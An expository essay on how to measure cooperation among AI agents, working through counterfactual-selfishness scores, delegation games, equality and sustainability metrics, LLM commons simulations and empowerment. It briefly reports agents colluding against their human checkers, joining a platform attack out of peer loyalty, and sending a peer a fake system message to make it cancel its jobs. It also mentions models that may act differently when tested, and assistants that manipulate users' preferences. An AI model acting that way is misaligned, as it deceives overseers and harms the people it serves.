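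Prices also favour people with more money. Suppose Ben needs a contractor urgently but can pay only 50 dollars, while Ana wants one for a minor job and can easily pay 200. A price of 100 dollars clears the contractor's inbox, but Ana can still carry out her plan and Ben learns to stop asking. Kirzner's criterion takes their different budgets as given, so it does not count this result as a failure.

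## Cooperation measured by how agents behave

If the scheduler refuses double bookings, Ana's and Ben's jobs never clash, even if neither assistant does anything for the other person. Most people would reserve "cooperation" for something more, such as an assistant leaving a slot free that it could have taken. A designer could try to measure such behavior directly by looking at what each agent does for the group.

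### Coordination mistaken for cooperation

*Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) argues that researchers who build multi-agent systems often use "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably. It cites one definition of coordination as managing the dependencies between activities that serve a goal, and one of cooperation as voluntarily entering a relationship with another agent to achieve a goal of the system. But usage varies a lot. Some researchers call agents cooperative if they share what they have observed or learned, and others if they all have the same utility function. One taxonomy treats cooperation as coordination between agents who aren't antagonistic.

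Agents that cooperate can look identical to agents that follow fixed instructions without adapting to each other. Suppose several robots harvest a field without colliding or picking the same row twice. They may be adjusting to one another, or each may be following a fixed route that its programmer chose to avoid overlap. Nandi and Eliott compare this ambiguity to the drawing that people can see as either a rabbit or a duck.

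People tend to approve of cooperation morally, so someone who hears that a group of agents is "cooperative" may trust it to be considerate when its designers only trained it to maximise a shared score. This concern is plausible, but the paper that raises it is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often anyone is misled. The paper leaves the definition of cooperation open, but it separates strategic cooperation, which benefits the agent, from sacrificial cooperation, where the agent gives something up with no guarantee of a return. Anyone measuring cooperation has to decide whether both count.

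### Comparing an agent with a selfish one

Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, complain that people usually evaluate cooperation on an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" basis. They start from the common idea that cooperative behaviour is good for the group, and compare what an agent did with what a self-interested agent would have done in its place. The calculation has three steps:

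1. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed. Only one agent's actions can now vary, so the game turns into a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker.
2. Find the behaviour that would earn this agent the most for itself over a chosen period.
3. Compare how the group did with how it would have done if the agent had behaved that way.

A simple formula that fits this description is

$$C_i = W_H(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - W_H(\pi_i^{\text{self}}, \pi_{-i})$$

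where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s actual behaviour, $\pi_i^{\text{self}}$ is the selfish alternative, $\pi_{-i}$ is how the others behave, and $W_H$ is the good of the group over $H$ steps. The user also chooses how much of the surrounding environment to include.

In the shared-machine example, take $W$ to be the sum of Ana's and Ben's payoffs, and suppose Ana's assistant takes only the morning. Its score depends on what Ben's assistant is like.

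| Ben's assistant | Total when Ana's takes the morning | What a selfish assistant would do | Total then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever is left | 6 | Take both slots | 4 | 2 |
| Has booked the afternoon and won't move | 6 | Take the morning | 6 | 0 |

Both rows end in the same split, but Ana's assistant gave something up only in the first. In the second, it avoided a clash that would have left Ana with nothing, so it coordinated but did not cooperate. If it had caused the clash out of spite, it would have scored $0 - 6 = -6$.

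The score also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the assistants share the machine for two days, and Ben's assistant lets Ana's assistant book first. If Ana's assistant takes both slots on the first day, Ben's assistant takes both on the second. A selfish assistant that plans for both days would share on the first day and take both slots on the second, which earns Ana 7 and the group $6 + 4 = 10$. An assistant that shares on both days earns the group 12, so it scores 2 over the whole period. If the designer scored each day separately, the same assistant would score 2 for each day. Over the longer period, sharing on the first day adds nothing to the score because it is in Ana's interest, so the measure comes close to counting only sacrificial cooperation.

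In the benchmarks that researchers call "fully cooperative", all the agents receive the same reward. A selfish agent in such a game already does whatever is best for the group, so by the formula above no agent can score more than zero. This is an odd result for games called cooperative, but it may be the right one, since no agent in them has to choose between itself and the others.

Barnett and colleagues tested their measure on varied behaviours in social dilemmas, where agents' interests partly conflict, and in predator-prey games that unfold over many moves. They concluded that defining cooperation clearly matters and that designers of cooperative systems can use the measure to check whether a system's behaviour really is cooperative. They describe the measure as simple to compute because the hard part is a single-agent problem. That is true in a simulator, where the researcher can replay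 the game with the other agents unchanged. In a live market, a designer would have to estimate how Ben's assistant would have reacted to a booking that Ana's assistant never made.

The measure also requires a decision about what is good for the group. If Ana's assistant gives up both slots, the sum is 4, the same as if it had taken both, so this generous act scores zero. A designer who counted only Ben's payoff would score it 4 and sharing 3. Comparing the assistant with a selfish agent also doesn't remove the problem of comparing different people's utilities. If someone multiplies all of Ana's utilities by ten, sharing scores $33 - 40 = -7$, as if it harmed the group.

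The formula measures only the difference an agent's action makes, not the agent's intention. If Ana's assistant crashes at noon and Ben's picks up the free slot, Ana's scores 2 even though the crash was an accident. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people consider both the intention and the difference when they judge whether someone helped.

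### Delegation games

An assistant can also go wrong by misunderstanding what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates this from failures to work well with other agents. It studies games in which each principal leaves all the decisions to one agent, whose utility function may differ from the principal's. Either kind of failure can come from the wrong preferences or from a lack of skill, so the paper defines four measures, each of which equals 1 when the problem it measures is absent.

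| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's |
| Individual skill | What an agent achieves with the best and worst it could do, given the others' behaviour |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total |
| Collective skill | What the agents achieve together with the worst result of selfish play and the best possible result |

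To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale the utility functions so that two functions describing the same preferences become identical. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's function and the principal's. It is 1 when the agent and principal have the same preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Let $\hat w_*$ be the highest average payoff the principals could get and $\hat w$ what they actually get. Then

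$$\hat w_* - \hat w \;\leq\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1 - \mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - \mathrm{CS})(w_* - w_0)\big] \;+\; R$$

The first term is the damage from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is individual alignment, $\hat m_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, $n$ is the number of principals, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The bracket concerns the agents' own average payoff. Its first part is the damage from individual mistakes, where $w_0$ is the average in the worst equilibrium and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest possible average once agents choose imperfectly. The second part is the damage from poor teamwork, where $w_*$ is the best possible average and $\mathrm{CS}$ is collective skill. The factor $r$ converts the agents' units into the principals', and $R$ is a remainder that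 vanishes if the conversion is the same for every pair.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants have exactly their principals' payoffs and never make individual mistakes. Each can either insist on both slots or accept a share. If only one insists, it gets both slots. If both accept, they split the slots, and if both insist, they clash. The clash is an equilibrium, because an assistant gets 0 whatever it does when the other insists. So $w_0$ is 0, $w_*$ is 3, and the bound reduces to $3(1 - \mathrm{CS})$. If Ana ends up with both slots, the average payoff is 2, collective skill is two thirds, and the bound gives a loss of at most 1, which is exactly what the principals lose compared with the split.

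If Ana and Ben each got their favourite outcome, they would average 4. No amount of skill can achieve this, because they can't both have the whole day. Sourbut and colleagues prove a separate bound on the gap between this ideal and the best achievable average, and the bound shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

Perfect alignment and skill guarantee only that the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. Suppose Ana's assistant uses her utilities multiplied by ten. Its preferences are identical to hers, so its individual alignment is 1. But if the two assistants maximise their own total utility, they give Ana both slots, because that brings their total to 40 instead of 33. Ben gets nothing, and the principals average 2 when they could have averaged 3.

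In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a scenic coastal road. One car's alignment with its passenger is a third, because the car prefers the motorway and the passenger prefers the view. The other car's alignment is five sixths. With individual skills of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective skill of 0.5, the passengers lose between 0.875 and 4.5 out of a best possible total of 10, a wide range even though all four measures are known exactly.

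Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. Principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than skill in small games. The same pattern held in larger games, though the bounds became looser. Skill was harder to estimate from data than alignment. If agents always play equally well, an observer may never see the better or worse outcomes they could have reached. The observer also has to watch agents act alone and together, since an agent can do well in one setting and badly in the other.

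### Whether agents need welfare of their own

The theorem uses the agents' average payoff, which Sourbut and colleagues call agent welfare. The term is awkward because software agents may have no welfare. A utility function can describe what a scheduling assistant will choose without implying that anything is good or bad for it. Even if the assistant had interests, nobody would know how to add its utility to another assistant's.

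They consider dropping the term "agent welfare". They want to capture whether the agents find mutual gains, and a Pareto improvement already expresses that without summing anything across agents. They keep the average because older theorems show that a point on the Pareto frontier usually also maximizes some weighted sum, so "agent welfare" can record whichever trade-offs the agents make. The weights might come from principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, and they needn't be fair.

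This seems right for assistants without interests, and it makes the principals' welfare the only thing that ultimately matters. But evaluating the principals' outcomes still requires a social welfare function, because the Pareto frontier alone doesn't determine whether Ben gets a slot. If the agents have interests too, their welfare needs the same treatment.

### Regard for other models

Some language models behave as if other models had welfare. Cassel and colleagues define "welfare regard" as a tendency to consider the good or harm one may do to others, for the others' own sake and not because they are useful. They tested five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven environments, including the shared computing queue.

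In one environment, the model manages a subagent whose code receives hostile comments from a reviewer. In another, a fellow agent posts on a shared channel that it is struggling with a proof. Claude, GPT and Gemini together offered comfort in 43% of the manager cases and 14% of the peer cases, perhaps because a manager feels, or imitates, a responsibility that a peer doesn't have. Kimi offered comfort about equally often in both roles, and Grok almost never did in either.

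Comforting another agent takes very little effort. No model filed a complaint about the hostile reviewer in more than 10% of its trials. Grok almost never offered kind words, but it was the most willing to give up its own places in the computing queue. Scoring only comfort instead of only queue behavior would move it from first place to last. Across all the environments, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time, and the other models did so between 27% and 32% of the time.

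Labels strongly affected how Claude treated other agents. In a test where agents compete for resources, Claude gave them 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. This matters for principals even if models have no welfare. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent offers worse terms to GPT agents than to Claude agents, so that some customers get worse loans because of the assistant they chose.

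The study can't establish why the models behaved as they did, so Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent" regard. A model that comforts a subagent may just be copying human manners or avoiding text that sounds distressed. One that gives up its place in a queue might assume that both agents are working towards the same goal, or treat the other as part of itself. The models' explanations don't settle this. In otherwise identical situations, Claude often said it was "maximizing efficiency" when it gave resources to peers labelled as Claude, and that it was focusing on its own task when it kept them from other peers. It is also unclear what would be good for a model, so some of the behaviour the researchers counted as kind may not benefit the recipient.

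It is hard to predict what the same model will do elsewhere without knowing its motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes this point about simulated dilemmas in general, and adds that models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Models mentioned suspecting a test in fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the welfare regard study, but a model could suspect one without saying so.

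Other agents can also exploit this kind of regard. Claude mostly stayed on its own task when a struggling peer expressed moderate distress or less, but nearly always left the task to help when the peer expressed high distress. Ben's assistant could therefore get the afternoon slot by sounding desperate. In the queue experiment, a Gemini agent tried a cruder trick by sending a Kimi agent a fake system message telling it to cancel its own jobs. Models that received such messages generally recognised that the other agent had sent them.

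### Cooperation against outsiders

A group can cooperate well at someone else's expense. Suppose Ana and Ben now own a machine each and rent computing time to their neighbour Carla, and their assistants set the prices. If both keep prices high, Ana and Ben earn 5 each and Carla gains nothing. If Ana's assistant undercuts Ben's, as a selfish assistant would, Ana earns 7, Ben earns 1, and Carla gains 6 because she can afford more computing. Keeping the price high therefore raises the owners' total from 8 to 10, so Ana's assistant scores 2 for cooperation. If the group includes Carla, the total is 10 with the high price and 14 with undercutting, so the same behaviour scores $-4$.

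*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicitly communicating. The paper defines cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. On this definition, sellers who collude are undermining cooperation, while sellers who compete hard may be taking part in it. This is the answer most people want, but it depends on the word "beneficial" in the definition, and someone still has to decide which equilibria benefit society.

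A game can make collusion less rewarding by giving everyone a way to gain together. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over territory and only one can win outright, so an alliance usually has a victim. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules so that players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than military units. All seven can then do well by disarming. Most of the agents they built from the language models of the time disarmed and earned high scores, but an aggressive player could easily exploit them. Mukobi and colleagues measured success by the product of the players' points, which falls to zero if any player gets nothing but does not protect anyone outside the game.

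Agents can also cooperate against the people supervising them. Developers often use one model to check another's work, and this fails if the checker covers for the model it is checking. Cassel and colleagues quote METR, which evaluates AI models, as finding that agents joined the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face from "a general inclination to help their peers". Helpfulness towards other agents is therefore a poor goal unless it also takes into account the people affected by their actions.

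### What still rests on preferences

The comparison with a selfish agent uses the agent's own payoffs to predict what a selfish agent would do, which doesn't imply that those payoffs are worth having. It also requires a measure of the group's good, which doesn't have to come from preferences. A designer could use people's health or their hours of access to the machine instead. Delegation games are less flexible, because alignment in them means having similar preferences.

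So both can be manipulated if the designer uses people's current preferences. Suppose Ana's assistant again persuades Ben to care only about how much Ana gets done. The split is now worth 6 in total and giving Ana both slots is worth 8, so an assistant that still leaves Ben the afternoon scores $-2$ for cooperation. If Ben's assistant adopts his new preferences, all four measures from delegation games can reach 1 even though Ben's own work never runs.

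*Welfare Diplomacy* avoids this because fixed rules determine its points, but that works only in a game whose rules define success. Counting acts of comfort or sharing doesn't require payoffs either, but it does require an assumption about what is good for the recipient. It can also give an agent credit for comforting someone it is about to outbid.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives an agent credit for its effect on what its teammates can do. If one player opens a path that another needs, the first deserves credit for the intention to help. The method measures how an action changes teammates' uncertainty about what to do next. It also swaps two agents' positions to check whether they would act alike, and gives credit for actions that bring them closer to consensus. Ana's assistant could earn credit for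 consensus by persuading Ben's assistant to agree that Ana should have the machine.

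## Equality, sustainability and other properties of the whole group

Consensus is a property that two assistants have only together. A designer can also judge a group by other shared properties, such as how equally its members share, whether a resource they all depend on lasts, or how often they fight. Some of these are easier to observe than utility because a designer can count things like slots in a schedule or fish in a fishery.

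### Measuring a group

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) sets out four measures of the whole group, which later simulations borrowed. Its agents learned to pick apples in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back faster if more are left nearby and a patch picked bare stays bare until the game restarts. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

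One measure is efficiency, the total that all agents collect. Another is equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is what agent $i$ collects over the whole game and $N$ is the number of agents. $G$ is 0 when all agents get the same amount. When one agent gets everything, $G$ is $(N-1)/N$, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.8 for five. A $G$ of 0.5 therefore means that one agent got everything in a group of two, but a less extreme split in a group of five.

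Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the average step on which agent $i$ collects something. In a ten-step game, agents who pick apples at every step score 5.5, and agents who strip the orchard by step four score 2.5. The formula has a loophole, since agents who wait and take everything on the last step score 10. The remaining measure, peace, is the average number of agents who are not out of the game because of the beam.

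These measures can move in opposite directions. At first the agents acted at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at picking that they emptied the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as at first. From about 1,500 games on, they learned to shoot each other with the beam. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, as a designer who cared only about peace would, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

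Perolat and colleagues thought that no single number could describe such a group. Researchers who want a single number have to choose how much weight to give each measure. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a combined score weighted towards survival and restraint.

### Sharing losses to reach a chosen target

A group target has no effect on agents who each learn to pursue their own reward, unless something connects the two. At a 2023 workshop, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, proposed doing this by making agents share one another's losses. Each agent starts with its own loss $\ell_i$, such as a commute time, and then learns to minimise a mixture:

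$$\tilde\ell_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\,\ell_i$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s loss that agent $j$ takes on. The agents still learn selfishly, but on these mixed losses, and the method adjusts the shares so that this leads towards the designer's goal. An earlier version was designed only to minimize the average loss. Kwon and colleagues substituted other goals.

They worked out what sharing can achieve in a small game. Two players each choose how much to cooperate, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1, with losses

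$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (1-x_2)^2, \qquad \ell_2 = x_2^2 + (1-x_1)^2$$

If each player minimises only their own loss, both choose 0 and each loses 1, although each would lose only 0.5 if both chose 0.5. If each player bears three quarters of their own loss and a quarter of the other's, player 1 minimises $0.75x_1^2 + 0.25(1-x_1)^2$ and chooses 0.25. If they share both losses equally, both choose 0.5.

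The designer can't reach other targets if the players must together bear every loss in full. Giving player 1 a larger share of player 2's loss makes player 1 cooperate more, but it also leaves player 2 with less of that loss, which makes player 2 cooperate more too. Their cooperation levels are therefore either both at most one half or both at least one half, so the designer can't get 0.2 from one and 0.8 from the other. If players may ignore part of a loss, the designer can reach every combination. Sharing losses also has no effect when all agents have the same loss, because any average of identical losses is that same loss.

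The traffic case uses four drivers and two routes. If the drivers split evenly, each takes 65 minutes. Opening a shortcut between the routes raises everyone's time to 80 minutes, because each driver gains by taking it whatever the others do. Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers to lower total time, inequality, both, or carbon emissions. Training on a goal gave the best result for that goal, except that total time fell further when the goal also included inequality.

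They then plotted each goal against the drivers' average loss. The method reduced inequality and emissions but increased that loss. In the emissions case, which assumed that trees along the roads absorb exhaust, the cleanest traffic pattern sent more cars down the shortcut, even though this could lengthen commutes. Another weakness of the inequality goal is that it doesn't distinguish the 65-minute outcome from the 80-minute one, because all four drivers take equally long in each.

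The last test was a game in which seven agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents trained to maximise the group's total harvested plenty, but two or three of them cleaned constantly while the others ate. Training for equality alone produced equal shares of few apples. A combined goal did about as well as the total and was much more equal:

$$\sum_i r_i - \sum_i |r_i - \bar r|$$

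where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\bar r$ is the average. Agents trained this way took turns, and they also did best on average with partners they had never met.

For two people, the combined goal always equals twice the lower payoff, so splitting the machine scores 6, and giving Ana both slots scores 0, the same as leaving the machine unused. In larger groups, the goal can reward destruction. If one of seven agents has seven apples and the others have none, the total is 7 and the deviations from the average add up to 12, for a score of $-5$. If nobody has any apples, the score is 0. The agents in the river game never reached such an outcome, but agents given the same formula in a harsher setting might.

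A designer can control what agents receive instead of changing what they want. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI planner learned to divide a common pool among human players, who decided how much to put back.

### Shared resources and language models

Most language models of 2024 were bad at preserving a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen of them in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. A total catch of 50 tons a month keeps the lake full. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, with the resource lasting twelve months in 53% of runs across this and two similar scenarios.

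The equality scores hardly reflected whether a group preserved the resource. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents ruined it in the first month of every run but still scored 91% for equality, compared with 94% for GPT-4o.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a harsher version. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves once its savings can't cover a shortfall. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve rounds with at least one agent left. "Scarce" means the lake shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents.

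| Model | Plentiful fish, no laws | Plentiful fish, laws | Scarce fish, laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences mean little. Still, five of the eight models preserved a plentiful lake in every run when they could write laws, and none did so when there wasn't enough for everyone.

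A good survival rate for the lake can also hide the deaths of most of the agents. Without laws, Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished the plentiful lake, and it lasted in every run. But on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end, because the others had starved while the lake was still full of fish.

Rehm's main measure is stricter and requires that nobody starve, but it doesn't count agents whom the group has voted out. Groups with laws met this standard in 2.5% of runs under scarcity. Letting the agents reason at length raised that to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a starting reserve of 100 units. The two remedies score equally on this measure, even though all eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members and ten of the eleven with a reserve kept all five members.

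Whether a shared resource survives depends on the rules as well as on the model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared pool of money. Groups of GPT-5 agents preserved the pool in every run when all four had equal rights. When one agent was a "king" who could take any amount after seeing what the others took, the pool always collapsed, after about four rounds on average. GPT-4o kings were more restrained and preserved the pool every time, though in one run that Borah shows in detail, the king took a large share in the final round, when there were no later rounds to preserve it for.

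Borah's results also show that the ranking of models can depend on the measure. With equal rights, GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.0 for efficiency and GPT-4o scored 0.81, yet GPT-4o's agents earned more in total, 1,052 to 925. The efficiency score is highest when a group takes as much as the pool can replace, but in this game the group earned more from money left in the pool than from money taken out.

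In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve and could not communicate. Each was told to keep its own electricity running. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all drained the reserve once demand exceeded its maximum refill rate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to later rounds. In this case, then, meeting a sustainability target would only have required the agents to act in their own interest.

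### Equal slots and equal payoffs

A measure of equality has to specify what should be equal. Suppose Ana's assistant has persuaded Ben to assign a value of 4 to Ana having both slots, 1 to the split and 0 to everything else. The table compares the Gini coefficients of the slots and the payoffs.

| Outcome | Slots | Payoffs before persuasion | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
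| Ana has both slots | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nobody uses the machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For the unused machine the formula gives zero divided by zero. The table follows the natural convention of treating two people with nothing as equal.)

If we measure equality in slots, the split scores the same as leaving the machine unused, so we also need a measure that rewards using the machine. If we measure it in payoffs instead, persuasion makes Ana's monopoly perfectly equal and the split unequal. Using payoffs also brings back the problem of comparing utilities between people. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten raises the Gini coefficient of the original split from 0 to 0.41, although nothing about the day has changed.

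Counting slots is therefore safer when an AI system can influence what people want. But the count also stays at 0.5 if Ben gave up the machine because he bought a faster laptop, and a scheduler that required equal slots would then waste an afternoon. It might also treat a quiet morning and a busy afternoon as equal when Ana and Ben don't.

### Levelling down

Suppose Ben's software won't run on the machine. The scheduler can give Ana both slots or leave the machine off. Equality of slots favours leaving it off, which hurts Ana and doesn't help Ben. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many take it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, because they doubt that a change can be an improvement if it makes nobody better off.

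In simulations, some groups with more equality were less likely to survive. Under scarcity and without laws, GPT-5.4 Mini's agents in Rehm's experiment had a Gini coefficient of only 1.8%, but none survived. With laws and longer reasoning, the coefficient rose to 21.4%, and 60% of runs ended with someone alive. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents. Without leaders, the groups scored 0.85 for equality and collapsed in the first of six cycles. With elected leaders, equality fell to 0.70 and 90% of the groups survived.

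An egalitarian can reply that equality is one good among several. Leaving the machine off would then be better in one respect and worse overall, and nobody has to recommend it. This is consistent, but it doesn't answer someone who denies that it is better even in one respect. It also leaves the designer to choose a weight, and the apple example shows how easily an innocent-looking formula gives equality too much. (A measure of equal slots also falls under Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, since it depends on something besides utilities.)

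Another reply is that inequality matters because of what it does to people. If Ana always has the machine, Ben may come to depend on her favours, or stop asking to use it. I find this more convincing, but it makes inequality a sign of possible harm rather than a harm in itself. The designer would do better to measure the harm directly where possible, and to give priority to whoever has least. That priority never requires taking something from Ana when Ben gains nothing.

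The case for making sustainability a target in its own right is stronger, because it can protect people who haven't been counted. Those who will need the lake in thirty years can't report their preferences or send an agent to bargain. A rule that the stock must last can protect them without an estimate of their utility. The target still matters because of individuals, and there is no point in preserving a lake if nobody benefits from it, now or later.

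### Who sets the target

Kwon and colleagues chose all their goals themselves, but suggested that users could state such goals in ordinary language or that a system could learn them from human feedback. Either method would again rely on people's preferences, this time about how the group should be, and an AI system could influence those too.

A designer can instead borrow a target from a public body. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses norms adapted from the United Nations code of conduct for responsible fishing, which covers honest reporting of catches as well as restraint. The target then comes from outside the laboratory, but most shared machines have no such code.

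In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that humans must keep authority over what a population of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and that those who hold this authority must be accountable to the people affected. Agents may then decide how to pursue the goal. By this standard, a company that owns the machine could reasonably require equal slots for its staff if Ana and Ben can challenge the rule, but the developer of Ana's assistant could not.

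A group could give a target authority by asking its members to vote, but Rehm's experiment suggests that the wording of the ballot can decide the result. Agents approved a law 8% of the time when a preview named the member it would remove, and 55% of the time when the same removal would happen only in a later round. Most of those who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not simply missed it. Under severe scarcity, 34% of agents voted for their own removal when the ballot carried no extra note. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest instead lowered it to 2.5%.

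These were language models, and people may be harder to persuade. But a group target gives an AI system a reason to try to persuade members to leave, since a member who agrees to go no longer counts as harmed. If Ben withdrew from the shared machine "for the good of the team", a scheduler that measured equality only among the remaining users would report a perfect score.

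## Empowerment of a single person

If someone talks Ben out of using the shared machine, his preferences change, but he can still book it for the afternoon unless somebody has also cancelled his access. A measure of what a person can bring about would have the same value before and after the persuasion, which makes it attractive to a designer who worries about manipulation.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind that could apply to any animal, person or robot. They noticed that very different creatures seem to seek situations with more options. Sugar lets a bacterium survive long enough to reach more places, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello improved once they noticed the value of mobility, meaning the number of moves open to them. But counting moves can mislead, because several moves may have the same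 result, and one move may have different results on different occasions.

Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. They treated the world as a channel, in which an agent sends a message by acting and receives it by sensing what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses afterwards. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that $S_{t+n}$ reveals about $A^n$. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on how the agent actually chooses them.

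Later definitions of empowerment often replace what the agent senses with the state of the world. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay defending empowerment, explains that under the original definition, someone could score very highly by typing into a program that repeats every word back.

### Two rooms and a key

Suppose Ben is in a room whose only door leads to a second room, and we record only which room he is in a minute later. If the door is locked and he has no key, nothing he does can change the result, so his empowerment is 0 bits. With a key, he can end up in either room, so his empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

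When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about. If each room has four desks and we record which desk Ben is at, he has 2 bits of empowerment without the key and 3 bits with it. Doubling the number of results always adds one bit, whether from one to two or from 512 to 1,024.

Variation that Ben doesn't control adds nothing to his empowerment. If a guard moves him between the rooms at random, his empowerment is 0. If the lock jams half the time, he has some empowerment, but less than if it always worked. Suppose he tries the door with probability $q$. He then ends up next door with probability $q/2$, and the room he ends up in gives $h(q/2) - q$ bits of information about whether he tried the door, where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability $p$. This is largest when $q$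 is 0.4, which makes his empowerment about 0.32 bits.

### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a person's actual behaviour in place of the maximum. This version is called effective empowerment. At each moment it measures how much the person's current action reveals about a later state $s^+$, and then adds up the results, giving less weight to later moments:

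$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the two-room example, Ben's effective empowerment for one decision is 1 bit if he goes next door half the time, 0.47 bits if he goes one time in ten, and 0 if he never goes.

This version has the advantage of leaving out things people could do only in theory. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that typing the right sequence of characters into a computer today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Under the maximum, that money counts almost as much as money in your bank account, although you have no way of finding the sequence.

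The score's main oddity is that it is also 0 if Ben always goes next door, so a person who knows what he wants and reliably gets it seems to have no influence. This matters less if Ben wants different things on different days, because an assistant that doesn't know his purpose sees his behaviour vary, but he could still lower his score by developing a routine.

### Helping without knowing the goal

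An assistant that doesn't know why Ben wants to leave the room can still unlock the door. Money, health and access to places help with so many goals that an assistant can usually do some good by providing them. In support of this, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and others. It applies when one action can lead to all the states that another can, or to equivalent ones, and to additional states as well. Under certain conditions, the first action is then the best choice for more of the goals someone might have, though not necessarily for a particular person's goals.

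*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that a safe AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values because it can simply empower us. On this view, the values that differ most from empowerment are probably the ones most likely to change, so building a mistaken version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous.

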